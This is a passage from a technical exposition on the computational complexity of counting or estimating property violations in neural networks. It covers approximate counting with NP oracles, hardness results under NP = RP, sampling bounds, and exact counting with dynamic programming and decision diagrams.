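For ε = 0.1, eight copies are enough, since the eighth root of 2 is about 1.091. In the example, the combined network has 800 input bits and 2³²⁰ violations. An estimate of 2³¹⁹ would be half the true number, but its eighth root is 8.3% below 2⁴⁰.

The number of copies is about 0.7/ε for small ε, so this trick can't produce exact counts in polynomial time. To find the last digit of a count near 2⁴⁰, we would need an ε of about 2⁻⁴⁰, which means several hundred billion copies.

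We can also improve the estimate by stopping earlier, when more violations remain, then counting those exactly and multiplying by 2ᵐ. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the expected number remaining is 4/ε², the relative error is below ε with probability at least 3/4, so an error of 10% requires about 400 remaining violations. The network keeps its original size, but the oracle must handle longer lists of violations.

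*Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) combines both methods. Its oracle is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas with arithmetic have a solution. In each query, the solver decides whether at least *a* solutions satisfy the parity conditions, where the user chooses *a*. The paper's formula for the number of copies gives the following values for an error of 10%.

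| Solutions the solver has to find (a) | Copies | Input bits, for a network with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 9 | 900 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 |

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) presents pact, a counter that does not use copies. Pact lists up to 73 surviving solutions to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 1.8. For a factor of 1.1, the paper's formula raises that limit to about 1,300. *A New Probabilistic Algorithm for Approximate Model Counting* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2017) presents a hashing-based counter that checks only whether any solution survives.

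Estimates can be much more accurate than these guarantees require. Shaw and Meel compared pact's estimates with the true counts for 64 formulas that were small enough to count exactly. The guarantee allowed an error of 80%, but the average error was 3% and the largest 26%.

### Between NP and exact counting

Estimating the number of violations within a constant factor is at least as hard as verification. Conversely, for ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs, Stockmeyer's theorem implies that a fast algorithm for verification would yield a fast randomized algorithm for estimation.

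Exact counting appears to be far harder than estimating. A randomized polynomial-time algorithm without an oracle can only answer questions on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy or below. An NP oracle raises this by one level, so Trevisan places approximate counting on the third level. (He adds that the argument needs some care because an estimate is not a yes-or-no question, so one has to rephrase it, for instance as deciding between "at least 2k" and "at most k" solutions.) By Toda's theorem, the whole hierarchy would therefore collapse to the third level if estimates were as powerful as exact counts.

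Stockmeyer also showed, as Fortnow reports, that the algorithm doesn't need random choices if it has an oracle for the second level. We can see why from a different test of the size of S. Let a hash function be a list of m parity functions, so that it assigns a string of m bits to every input. We ask:

*Do there exist m hash functions such that, for every violation, at least one of them gives it a string that no other violation gets?*

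This question has the form "does there exist ... such that for all ...", which puts it on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each hash function has only 2ᵐ possible strings, so it can single out at most 2ᵐ violations, and the answer is no if S has more than m · 2ᵐ members. If S has at most 2^(m−1) members and the m functions are chosen independently at random, a given violation shares its string with another one under each function with probability at most 1/2. The probability that no function singles it out is then at most 2⁻ᵐ. The expected number of violations that no function singles out is therefore at most 1/2, so some choice of functions leaves none and the answer is yes.

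With 2⁴⁰ violations, the answer is no for m = 34 and yes for m = 41. For m from 35 to 40 it could be either, so this test is much coarser than the randomized one. Using copies of the network again removes the difference, because the uncertainty grows slowly with the number of copies and taking the root shrinks it quickly.

If P = NP, we could answer this second-level question in polynomial time, so we could estimate the number of violations efficiently without an oracle or random choices.

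An NP oracle may be enough even without randomness. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (2025) cites a result by Shaltiel and Umans that gives such an algorithm under an assumption about how well deterministic algorithms can imitate random choices. The same paper notes that the algorithm can fix all its questions to the oracle in advance. The search above can also do this because the question for one value of m doesn't depend on the answers for others, so with enough computers we could ask them all at the same time.

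Estimates also answer many questions that are PP-complete in general, provided the numbers being compared aren't too close. To choose the safer of two networks, we can estimate each network's number of violations to within a factor of 1.1. If one network has over 21% more violations than the other, its estimate will be higher whenever both estimates are within that factor. Likewise, we can test whether a violation rate exceeds one in a million, unless the true rate is within 10% of that limit.

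### How many questions are necessary?

If we increase m one step at a time, we may have to test 95 values of m for a network with 100 input bits. According to *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), practical counters long used this kind of linear search, so the number of solver calls grew in proportion to n. These calls also take by far the most computing time. Binary search needs to test only seven values of m. But if we take a majority vote for each value, all the votes have to be right, so the number of repetitions per value must grow slightly with n. The total number of solver calls is then proportional to log n · log log n.

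Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2016), in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference*, reduced the number of calls to the order of log n. They did this by keeping the existing conditions and only adding new ones. Every violation that satisfies the first 36 conditions then also satisfies the first 33, so the answer can change from yes to no only once. Their counter was 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones.

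In the example with 2⁴⁰ violations, the last yes now comes with 33, 34 or 35 conditions, unless fewer than 48 violations satisfy the first 33 or at least 48 satisfy the first 36. By the bounds in the table, the probability that either happens is below 4%. So one binary search with seven questions gives an estimate within a factor of 2 with probability above 96%. For more confidence, we can repeat the search and take the median. The number of repetitions depends on the confidence we want, not on n.

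Yes-or-no answers can't do much better. The number of violations can have about n orders of magnitude, from 1 to 2ⁿ, and q answers can distinguish at most 2ᵠ cases, so we need at least about log₂ n questions. This lower bound goes back to Stockmeyer, but accounts differ on whether he also had a matching algorithm. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Model Counting*, credit him with one, while Gharibian and Kamminga (2024), in *BQP, meet NP*, write that his algorithm needed log n · log log n questions and that the 2016 paper closed the gap.

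This lower bound doesn't cover real verifiers, because they return a counterexample along with the answer "yes". Although a counterexample contains n bits of information, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that it can't reduce the number of calls by much for algorithms that can ask for a solution in any set A of inputs but can't read the formula. Such an algorithm needs on the order of log n / log log n calls, even if the oracle always returns a uniformly random solution from A.

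The proof uses formulas whose solutions are scattered almost at random, with one solution per 2^ℓ inputs for an unknown ℓ. Suppose we ask the oracle for a solution in a set A of inputs. If A has far fewer than 2^ℓ members, it almost certainly contains no solution. If it has far more, the oracle returns what looks like a random member of A, whatever the exact value of ℓ. In both cases we learn little more than whether A was too small. We learn more only when A has roughly 2^ℓ members, and to choose such a set we must already know ℓ fairly well.

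Gharibian and Kamminga asked whether a quantum computer needs fewer questions, since it can put many to the oracle at once, in superposition. It does for finding a solution. A classical algorithm probably needs about n questions, one for each bit of the solution, but they show that on the order of log n quantum questions are enough. The quantum algorithm first estimates the number of solutions. It then adds the right number of parity conditions to leave exactly one solution with constant probability, and reads off all n bits with a single quantum question.

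Quantum algorithms have no such advantage for counting. If one could estimate the count with fewer than about log n questions to the NP oracle, the same steps would also find a solution with that few questions. Gharibian and Kamminga prove that this is impossible when the algorithm can't look inside the formula.

Gharibian and Kamminga also consider algorithms that can read the formula, just as we can read a network's weights. Their result concerns P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. If a classical algorithm that can read the formula needed substantially fewer than log n questions, a randomized algorithm could solve some of the hardest problems in P^NP with substantially fewer than n. This doesn't prove that log n questions are necessary, but they argue that a classical algorithm needing substantially fewer would be surprising.

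### A complete verifier as the oracle

The number of questions is already close to the minimum, so the time an estimate takes depends mainly on how long the verifier spends on each one. These questions are harder than ordinary verification questions because they include the parity conditions.

A ReLU network can compute parities, so any complete verifier for general ReLU networks can in principle answer these questions. If s is the sum of the chosen input bits, its parity is

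$$s - 2\max(0,\,s-1) + 2\max(0,\,s-2) - 2\max(0,\,s-3) + \dots$$

For example, when s = 3, this is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With 100 input bits, a random condition involves about 50 of them and takes about 50 neurons. The 34 conditions therefore add about 1,700 neurons, which run alongside the original network. An input counts as a violation only if it violates the original property and all the parities have the required values. To find 48 survivors, we can call the verifier repeatedly, each time excluding the violations already found.

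Verifiers save time by ruling out whole regions of inputs at once, which parity conditions make difficult. If a condition involves 50 bits, fixing 49 of them still leaves the parity undecided, so a verifier that fixes bits one after another can't use the condition to discard a branch until it has fixed all 50. The conditions also break up any pattern in the violations. If the violations originally fill a block of neighbouring inputs, the survivors are scattered across it.

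Adding parity conditions can make an easy question hard, even for a single neuron. Take a threshold neuron that fires when at most w of its inputs are 1. Setting all inputs to 0 makes it fire, and a list of parity conditions can be solved as a system of linear equations. But finding an input that makes the neuron fire and also satisfies the parity conditions is the decoding problem for linear error-correcting codes, which is NP-complete. Stockmeyer's method therefore doesn't automatically give fast estimates for networks that are easy to verify.

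If the inputs are real numbers, we can apply the parity conditions to the cells of a grid. Chistikov and colleagues divide the input box into small cubes and estimate how many contain a solution. Cubes on the boundary of the solution region make the estimate slightly too large, so the guarantee bounds the additive error. For ReLU networks with linear conditions, a finer grid also gives a multiplicative guarantee. The violations form polytopes whose corner coordinates have polynomially many digits, and their total volume is either 0 or at least 2⁻ᴸ, where L is polynomial in the size of the network. A step size with polynomially many digits makes the volume of the boundary cubes negligible compared with 2⁻ᴸ.

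Experiments by Shaw and Meel give an idea of how long estimation takes in practice, although they concern general formulas about bits, arrays and floating-point numbers. They left out every formula for which their solver couldn't find a solution within 5 seconds. With an hour for each of the remaining 3,119 formulas, pact finished counting the solutions of only 456, and the tool by Chistikov and colleagues finished 83. Part of the reason is the number of solver calls, because pact repeats the search dozens of times and may list up to 73 remaining solutions at each step.

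Parity conditions worked better than the two alternatives Shaw and Meel tried, both of which use multiplication. A single multiplication-based condition can reduce the solutions to about a sixteenth, so fewer conditions are needed, but pact counted only 33 formulas with one alternative and 40 with the other. Parity did better partly because pact contains a SAT solver with built-in methods for parity conditions. A ReLU verifier would need a similar component to get the same benefit.

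Baluta and colleagues avoid this problem for binarized networks by translating the network and the property into a CNF formula and passing it to an existing approximate counter. The formula has many auxiliary variables, but the parity conditions can leave them out because the counter only has to count the different settings of the input variables.

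## Why can tiny violation rates not be estimated efficiently?

Stockmeyer's method needs an NP oracle to estimate the number of violations efficiently. Without one, an FPRAS for general networks exists if and only if NP = RP. If NP = RP, a fast randomized algorithm for NP questions could replace the oracle in Stockmeyer's method. Few researchers expect such an estimator because its existence would imply NP = RP.

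### Telling zero violations from one

An estimate within a fixed factor of the true count, even a factor of a million, is 0 exactly when there are no violations. An efficient estimator would therefore also solve the verification problem, which is NP-complete.

An FPRAS may fail with probability up to 1/4, so this argument only gives a BPP algorithm for NP questions. To get an RP algorithm, we use the estimator to search for a violation one input bit at a time, repeating each estimate enough times that all of them are probably right. We then run the network on the input we found and answer "yes" only if it violates the property. A bad estimate can now only cause a wrong "no", so NP = RP.

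The lecture notes *Inapproximability* state that any counting problem whose yes-or-no version is NP-complete has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. Barceló and colleagues apply this result to ReLU networks, which can compute any Boolean formula.

This argument only shows that it is hard to distinguish networks with no violations from networks with some. In practice, we often know that a network has violations, as with 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The argument leaves open whether estimation becomes feasible once a verifier has found a first violation.

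### Networks with a known violation

A small change to the network removes this hope. Take a formula φ with n variables, and let F(x) be a ReLU network that outputs 1 if x satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. Add a switch input s and m further inputs u₁, ..., uₘ, all of them 0 or 1, and let the new network compute

$$\max(0,\ s + F(x) - 1)\ +\ \max\Bigl(0,\ 1 - s - \sum_i x_i - \sum_j u_j\Bigr).$$

An output of 1 is a violation. When s is 0, the first term is 0, and the second is 1 only if all the other inputs are 0 as well. This gives exactly one violation, which we know in advance. When s is 1, the second term is 0 and the first equals F(x), so the u inputs have no effect. Each satisfying assignment then gives 2ᵐ violations, one for each setting of the u inputs. Writing #φ for the number of satisfying assignments, we get

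$$\text{number of violations} = 1 + 2^m \cdot \#\varphi.$$

In the running example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) with m = 2, the network violates the property on 1 + 4 · 4 = 17 of the 64 inputs. For an unsatisfiable formula with three variables and the same m, it would violate the property on 1 of the 64.

With n = m = 100, the network has 201 inputs. If φ is unsatisfiable, the violation rate is 2⁻²⁰¹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹. If φ has a single satisfying assignment, the rate is just above 2⁻¹⁰¹, or about 4 × 10⁻³¹. These rates differ by a factor of about 10³⁰, but an efficient estimator that could distinguish them for every formula would solve SAT. Even an estimator guaranteed to be accurate only within a factor of 2⁵⁰ would be enough, because the estimated number of violating inputs would be at most 2⁵⁰ if φ is unsatisfiable and above 2⁵⁰ if it is satisfiable.

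Unless NP = RP, no efficient estimator can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2^(m/2) of the true count. When m is much larger than n, which the construction allows, this factor is close to the worst possible. If a network has N input bits and at least one violation, the count lies between 1 and 2ᴺ, so we can guess 2^(N/2) without looking at the network and always be within a factor of 2^(N/2). With n = 100 and m = n² = 10,000, N is about 10,100, so this guess is within a factor of about 2⁵⁰⁵⁰, while no efficient estimator can guarantee a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ unless NP = RP.

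The known violation doesn't help because it is unrelated to the others. Fixing s at 1 leaves the original verification question, which is as hard as before.

### Easy to verify, hard to estimate

For some networks, every verification question is easy, including those with some inputs fixed, and estimation is still hard. Take formulas without negation whose clauses have two variables each, such as (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c). The corresponding network is

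$$y = 2 - \max(0,\ 1-a-b) - \max(0,\ 1-b-c),$$

and a violation is an output of 2. Setting all inputs to 1 always gives a violation. If someone fixes a few inputs, we set the rest to 1 and run the network once. If this isn't a violation, no other setting is.

To see why the counts are hard to estimate, we can draw each variable as a vertex of a graph and each clause as an edge. An input is a violation exactly when no edge has a 0 at both ends, which means that the vertices set to 0 form an independent set (a set with no edges between its vertices). The violations therefore correspond one-to-one to the graph's independent sets. In the example, the graph is a path from a through b to c. Its independent sets are the empty set, the three single vertices and {a, c}, so the network has 5 violations among its 8 inputs.

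*Inapproximability* gives a short proof that the number of independent sets has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. It starts from the NP-complete question of whether a graph with n vertices has an independent set of size k. In the corresponding formula, we replace each variable with r copies and each clause with r² clauses, one for each pair of copies. We call an original vertex "chosen" if at least one of its copies is 0. The chosen vertices form an independent set of the original graph, and each chosen vertex allows 2ʳ − 1 settings of its copies. An independent set of size k therefore accounts for (2ʳ − 1)ᵏ violations, so the largest sets contribute by far the most.

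Let r = n + 2. If the original graph has an independent set of size k, there are at least (2ʳ − 1)ᵏ violations. If it doesn't, there are at most 2ⁿ independent sets, each contributing at most (2ʳ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ violations, for a total of at most 2ⁿ(2ʳ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹. The first bound is more than three times the second, so an estimate within a factor of 1.7 is enough to determine which case holds.

For three vertices, r is 5. The path has an independent set of size 2, so its network has 1 + 3 · 31 + 31² = 1,055 violations. A triangle has none, so its network has only 1 + 3 · 31 = 94. Larger values of r widen the gap. According to the lecture notes, the number of violations therefore cannot be estimated efficiently, even within a fixed exponential factor, unless NP = RP.

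So for these networks it is easy to find an input that violates the property, but NP-hard to find one with as many zeros as possible. A rough estimate of the number of violating inputs would show how many zeros are possible.

### Six clauses per input

The copies make each input appear in many clauses. The count might be easier to estimate if each input appeared in only a few, that is, if each vertex of the graph had only a few edges.

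By the early 2000s, an FPRAS existed for counting independent sets in graphs with at most four edges per vertex. Dyer, Frieze and Jerrum (2002), in *On Counting Independent Sets in Sparse Graphs*, proved that none exists for 25 edges per vertex unless NP = RP. They showed that even estimating the logarithm of the count within 0.01% is hard, although that margin allows the estimate of the count itself to be wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They suspected that the hardness begins at six edges per vertex.

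*Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (Sly, 2010) confirmed this. Unless NP = RP, there is no FPRAS for six or more edges per vertex, while Weitz had already shown how to estimate the count efficiently for up to five. Sly's proof uses random bipartite graphs, whose edges only run between two halves of the vertices. With six edges per vertex, nearly all independent sets take most of their vertices from one half, so each graph behaves like a bit. Sly replaces every vertex of another graph H with such a bit and connects neighbouring bits so that opposite values allow more independent sets. Most independent sets then correspond to ways of dividing H in two that cut as many edges as possible, and finding such a division is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT.

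These networks have tiny violation rates. A network with 1,000 inputs, each in six two-input clauses, has 3,000 clauses. Each clause shares an input with at most ten others, so we can pick at least 273 clauses that share no inputs with one another. Each of these is true for 3/4 of the settings of its two inputs, so the violation rate is at most (3/4)²⁷³, which is below 10⁻³⁴.

The change between five and six assumes uniformly random inputs. Suppose instead that each input bit is independently 0 with probability q. The probability of a violation with k zeros is then proportional to λᵏ, where λ = q/(1 − q). Physicists call this weighting of independent sets the hard-core model, a simple model of a gas whose particles can't be neighbours. If each input appears in at most d clauses, where d is at least 3, estimating the probability of a violation becomes hard when λ exceeds

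$$\lambda_c = \frac{(d-1)^{d-1}}{(d-2)^d}.$$

The table converts this threshold into a probability for each input bit.

| Clauses per input (d) | λ_c | Estimation is hard if each bit is 0 with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 27% |

Uniform inputs have q = 50%, which is just below the threshold for five clauses and above the threshold for six. The same network's violation rate can therefore be easy or hard to estimate, depending on how its inputs are distributed.

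Sly proved hardness for values of λ just above the threshold λ_c, and later papers extended the result to all larger values. Ju, Liu and Yin (2026), in *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition*, studied how quickly the running time grows just above the threshold. If λ is (1 + δ)λ_c for a small δ, the number of steps in the standard random-walk method grows exponentially in nδ²/d, where n is the number of vertices. For fixed d, the number of steps remains polynomial as long as δ is at most of the order of √(log n / n). If δ shrinks more slowly, for example like n^(−0.4), no polynomial-time method works unless NP = RP.

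### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2004, Dyer, Goldberg, Greenhill and Jerrum compared counting problems using reductions that preserve approximation, so that an FPRAS for one problem yields an FPRAS for the other. Some problems have an FPRAS, while others, including counting independent sets, are as hard to approximate as #SAT. They also found a group of problems equivalent to #BIS, the problem of counting independent sets in bipartite graphs. Nobody has found an FPRAS for these problems or proved that they are NP-hard to approximate.

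Formulas made of implications (¬x ∨ y) belong to this group. The 20-variable chain above is one such formula, although its count is easy to compute. A network represents an implication with the neuron max(0, x − y). Negating every variable in one half of a bipartite graph turns each clause (x ∨ y) into an implication.

Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum later proved a theorem that covers all formulas built from a fixed, finite set of constraint types. Every such set gives a counting problem that is solvable exactly in polynomial time, equivalent to #BIS, or equivalent to #SAT. *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^{1/3})) Time* (Liu and Yin, 2026) summarizes the theorem. The table gives examples.

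| Constraints in the formula | Finding a solution | Estimating the number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Parity conditions on three variables | polynomial time | polynomial time, even exactly |
| Implications (¬x ∨ y) | trivial | open |
| ORs without negation (x ∨ y) | trivial | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |
| Clauses with three literals | NP-complete | no FPRAS unless NP = RP |

A single threshold neuron falls outside this classification because its weights can be arbitrarily long, and it does have an efficient estimator.

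There is growing evidence that #BIS is easier to approximate than #SAT. Liu and Yin give a randomized algorithm for #BIS whose running time is exponential only in about the cube root of the number of vertices. Narang (2026), in *Separations between #BIS and #IS*, considers graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1 and large enough λ, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the weighted count within a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ when such a graph is bipartite, but doing this for all such graphs is NP-hard.

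### What random sampling can estimate

If violations aren't too rare, random sampling can also estimate their rate with a small multiplicative error. Let p be the violation rate. By a standard bound on sums of independent events, the fraction of violations among T random inputs is off by more than a factor 1 ± ε with probability at most 2e^(−ε²pT/3). For an error probability of at most δ, it is therefore enough to take

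$$T = \frac{3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,p}.$$

Showing only that the rate is low takes fewer runs. If the rate were p or more, the probability that T random inputs include no violation would be at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which is below e^(−pT). So after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

runs without a violation, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is below p. The table shows both numbers for a confidence of 99.9%.

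| Violation rate p | Runs to estimate it within 10% | Runs without a violation to show that the rate is below p |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.3 million | 6,900 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 billion | 6.9 million |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.9 × 10³³ | 8.8 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion runs per second, the estimate takes about two seconds for a rate of one in a million and about 9 × 10¹⁶ years for a rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The first formula requires a value for p, which we don't know in advance. We can instead keep sampling until we have found a fixed number of violations, about 2,400 for the accuracy in the table, and estimate p by dividing this number by the number of runs. Sampling then takes longer the rarer violations are, and never stops if there are none.

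Suppose we know that a network with N inputs has a violation rate of at least 1/Nᶜ, for some fixed c. Sampling then needs a number of runs polynomial in N and 1/ε, so it is an FPRAS. The hardness results therefore can't apply to such networks unless NP = RP.

### How small a rate has to be

Rates only slightly smaller than 1/Nᶜ are already hard. If we add unused inputs to a network, its violation rate stays the same, but N grows, so a polynomial-time estimator may take longer. A network for a satisfiable formula of length L has a violation rate of at least 2⁻ᴸ. If we add inputs until N is about 2^√L, this bound becomes

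$$2^{-(\log_2 N)^2}.$$

For N = 1,024, this bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whereas 1/N² is about one in a million. An estimator that ran in polynomial time for all rates above the bound could solve SAT in time of about 2^(c√L), for some constant c. This wouldn't prove NP = RP, but it would be far faster than any known SAT algorithm.

Until October 2026, complexity theorists would have ruled this out with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above 0. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it. For any fixed clause length, these algorithms count the satisfying assignments exactly in time

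$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. The version for randomized algorithms rules out the estimator above. It also rules out efficient estimation if we replace the exponent 2 in the bound on the rate with any fixed number above 1. With an exponent of 1, the bound is 1/N, and sampling works.

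The two new algorithms have no practical use for counting violations. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that neither is meant to be run. For one of them, the proven bound on running time, in terms of the number of clauses, is better than trying all assignments only when the logarithm of that number exceeds 8,000.

The refutation does affect the theorem by Feischl and colleagues that no algorithm can estimate a ReLU network's average output at a better rate than random sampling. Their proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose usual form concerns clauses of fixed length and has also been refuted. A version for clauses of unlimited length is still open.

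### Running the network or reading its weights

All the hardness results above apply even to methods that read the network's weights, but they depend on unproven assumptions such as NP ≠ RP. A stronger limit, which needs no such assumption, applies to methods that only run the network and look at its outputs.

A single threshold neuron can fire only when 100 of its input bits match a secret password. Its weights are +1 where the password has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and its threshold is the number of 1s in the password. If firing is the violation, the violation rate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone who can see the weights can read off the password and the exact rate.

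Now suppose we can only run the neuron on inputs of our choice, and the password is random. Until we guess it, every run returns "no violation" and rules out only the password we tried, so we can't distinguish this neuron from one that never fires. After 10²⁰ runs, the probability of having found the password is still below one in ten billion. By the same argument, if the violation rate is p, a method needs at least about 1/(2p) runs for an even chance of seeing a violation, and this would be true even if P = NP.

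The password example shows that sampling methods can't give sound relative estimates from only polynomially many samples, even if NP = RP. Baluta and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that such a method would imply NP = RP, so their argument needs the assumption that NP ≠ RP.

We could also start from a known violation and look for others nearby. A typical method is a random walk that changes some input bits at each step and only moves to other violations. After enough steps, it reaches a nearly uniform random violation, and we could estimate the count from such samples. But this is efficient only if the walk can quickly reach all parts of the set of violations.

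Dyer and colleagues proved that a random walk over a graph's independent sets can take exponentially many steps if it adds or removes at most 0.35n vertices per step. Their result covers random bipartite graphs with n vertices in each half and six or more edges per vertex. Most independent sets in these graphs take many more vertices from one half than from the other. To get from sets mostly in the left half to sets mostly in the right, the walk has to pass through nearly balanced sets, which are rarer by a factor of at least e^(0.0004n) for large n, or about 10¹⁷ when n is 100,000.

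Other methods can avoid this bottleneck by using the structure of the graph. For example, the random walk is also slow on almost all random bipartite graphs in which every vertex has the same, sufficiently large number of edges, but Liu and Yin report that efficient algorithms now exist for almost all of these graphs.

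## Which networks can be counted exactly in polynomial time?

Exact counting takes polynomial time for some restricted networks, although it is #P-complete for ReLU networks in general. When each input is 0 or 1, the fast methods read the bits one at a time and group partial inputs that have the same effect on the rest of the calculation, which is efficient if there are few groups. When inputs are real numbers, we can add up the volume of violating inputs in each of the network's linear pieces. This is efficient if there are few pieces.

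### Small whole-number weights

Exact counting is easy for a single threshold neuron if its weights are small whole numbers. Barceló and colleagues prove this with dynamic programming, a method that builds up a table of partial results. The table records how many settings of the inputs read so far give each possible sum. For the weights 1, 2 and 3, it looks like this:

| Inputs read | Sum 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
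|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ (weight 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (weight 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A new input is either 0, which leaves the sum unchanged, or 1, which adds its weight. Each row is therefore the previous row plus a copy of it shifted right by the new weight. If the threshold is 3, the neuron fires on 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 of the 8 inputs. Replacing x with 1 − x reverses the sign of a weight, so the method also handles negative weights.

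With 100 inputs and weights of up to 1,000, the table has at most 100,001 columns, so counting takes about 10 million additions instead of 2¹⁰⁰ runs of the neuron. Each extra decimal digit in the weights makes the table ten times as wide. With the 500-digit weights in the #P-completeness proof, the table would be far too large to compute.

Some neurons with fractional weights behave like neurons with small integer weights. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that fires when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. On all eight inputs, it gives the same output as a neuron that fires when A + B − C ≥ 1. But rounding the weights can change some outputs, and the count is then exact only for the rounded neuron.

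Small weights alone don't help with larger networks, because the hard networks built from 3-SAT formulas only have the weights −1, 0 and 1.

### Decision diagrams

We can also draw the table as a graph, with one node for each partial sum in each row. This graph is a binary decision diagram. Each node tests one input bit and has two outgoing arrows, one for each value of the bit. Following the arrows from the start node leads to one of two end points, "violation" or "no violation".

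If no path tests the same bit twice, counting takes a single pass through the diagram. The share of violations is 1 at one end point and 0 at the other. At every other node, it is the average of the shares at the two nodes its arrows lead to. A diagram for the running example, (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), tests x₁ first, then x₂ if x₁ is false or x₃ if x₁ is true. The x₂ and x₃ nodes both have a share of 1/2, so the start node does too, which gives 4 of the 8 assignments.

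Decision trees are diagrams of this kind, so we can also count their violations quickly. However, Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of k features is enough to guarantee a tree's decision is NP-complete. For a single threshold neuron with long weights, that question is easy to answer but counting violations is hard.

The difficulty for neural networks is obtaining a small diagram. For a neuron with whole-number weights, Shi and colleagues give a bound on the order of n·W nodes, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For arbitrary weights, the bound is on the order of 2^(n/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. This bound holds because the first half of the inputs gives at most 2^(n/2) partial sums. After that, the only thing that matters is which settings of the remaining inputs reach the threshold,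 and there are at most 2^(n/2) + 1 possible sets of such settings. With the whole-number method, Shi and colleagues compiled neurons with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens in earlier work.

To get a diagram for a whole network, we have to combine the diagrams of its neurons. *BDD4BNN* (2021) does this for binarized networks one block of layers at a time, composing the diagram for the blocks so far with the diagram for the next block. The AND of two diagrams with s and t nodes can need about s·t nodes, so each added neuron can multiply the size.

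The order in which a diagram tests the inputs can change its size exponentially. Suppose a network has binary inputs x₁, ..., xₙ and y₁, ..., yₙ, and violates the property exactly when every xᵢ equals yᵢ. If the diagram tests each xᵢ immediately before yᵢ, it needs three nodes per pair, or 150 for n = 50. If it tests all the x inputs first, it needs at least 2⁵⁰ nodes, because each setting of the x inputs requires different y values and so must lead to a different node.

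A good variable order is not always enough to make counting fast. If we could compile every network into a small diagram in polynomial time, we could also count its violations in polynomial time, and therefore solve every problem in #P in polynomial time.

More general circuits can be much smaller than diagrams and still allow fast counting if they follow two rules. The inputs of an AND gate must have no variables in common, so that their shares multiply. No two inputs of an OR gate can be true at the same time, so that their shares add up. Shi and colleagues compile networks into such circuits, and *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) uses a closely related class. However, compiling a network into such a circuit can't always be fast, for the same reason as with diagrams.

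### A small first layer

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies which restrictions make binarized networks tractable. The paper is about SHAP scores, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a decision, but its method also counts inputs.

Limiting the depth doesn't help. With a single hidden layer, a binarized network can already represent a 3-SAT formula, so counting is #P-hard. (If every weight has to be +1 or −1, the proof needs the same repair as the one by Baluta and colleagues.)

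Limiting the width does help. A neuron in the first layer of a binarized network fires if at least R of its inputs are true, once we have negated those with weight −1. We can therefore read the input bits one at a time and keep a counter for each of these neurons. A counter can stop at R, since the neuron then fires whatever comes next. Once we have read all the bits, the counters determine which first-layer neurons fire, and therefore the network's output.

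If the first layer has k neurons and R is the largest threshold, the counters have at most (R + 1)ᵏ joint states. For each state, we record how many partial inputs lead to it, as in the table for a single neuron.

| Neurons in the first layer | Largest threshold R | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 132,651 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 3 | 1,048,576 |

R can be as large as the number of inputs, so for a fixed width the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with the width. If R is also fixed, the exponent depends on neither R nor the width. Marzouk and colleagues state their main theorem in terms of the width of the whole network, but the construction in their appendix shows that only the first layer's width affects the exponent. The later layers can have any width and depth, because we run them only once for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of firing neurons.

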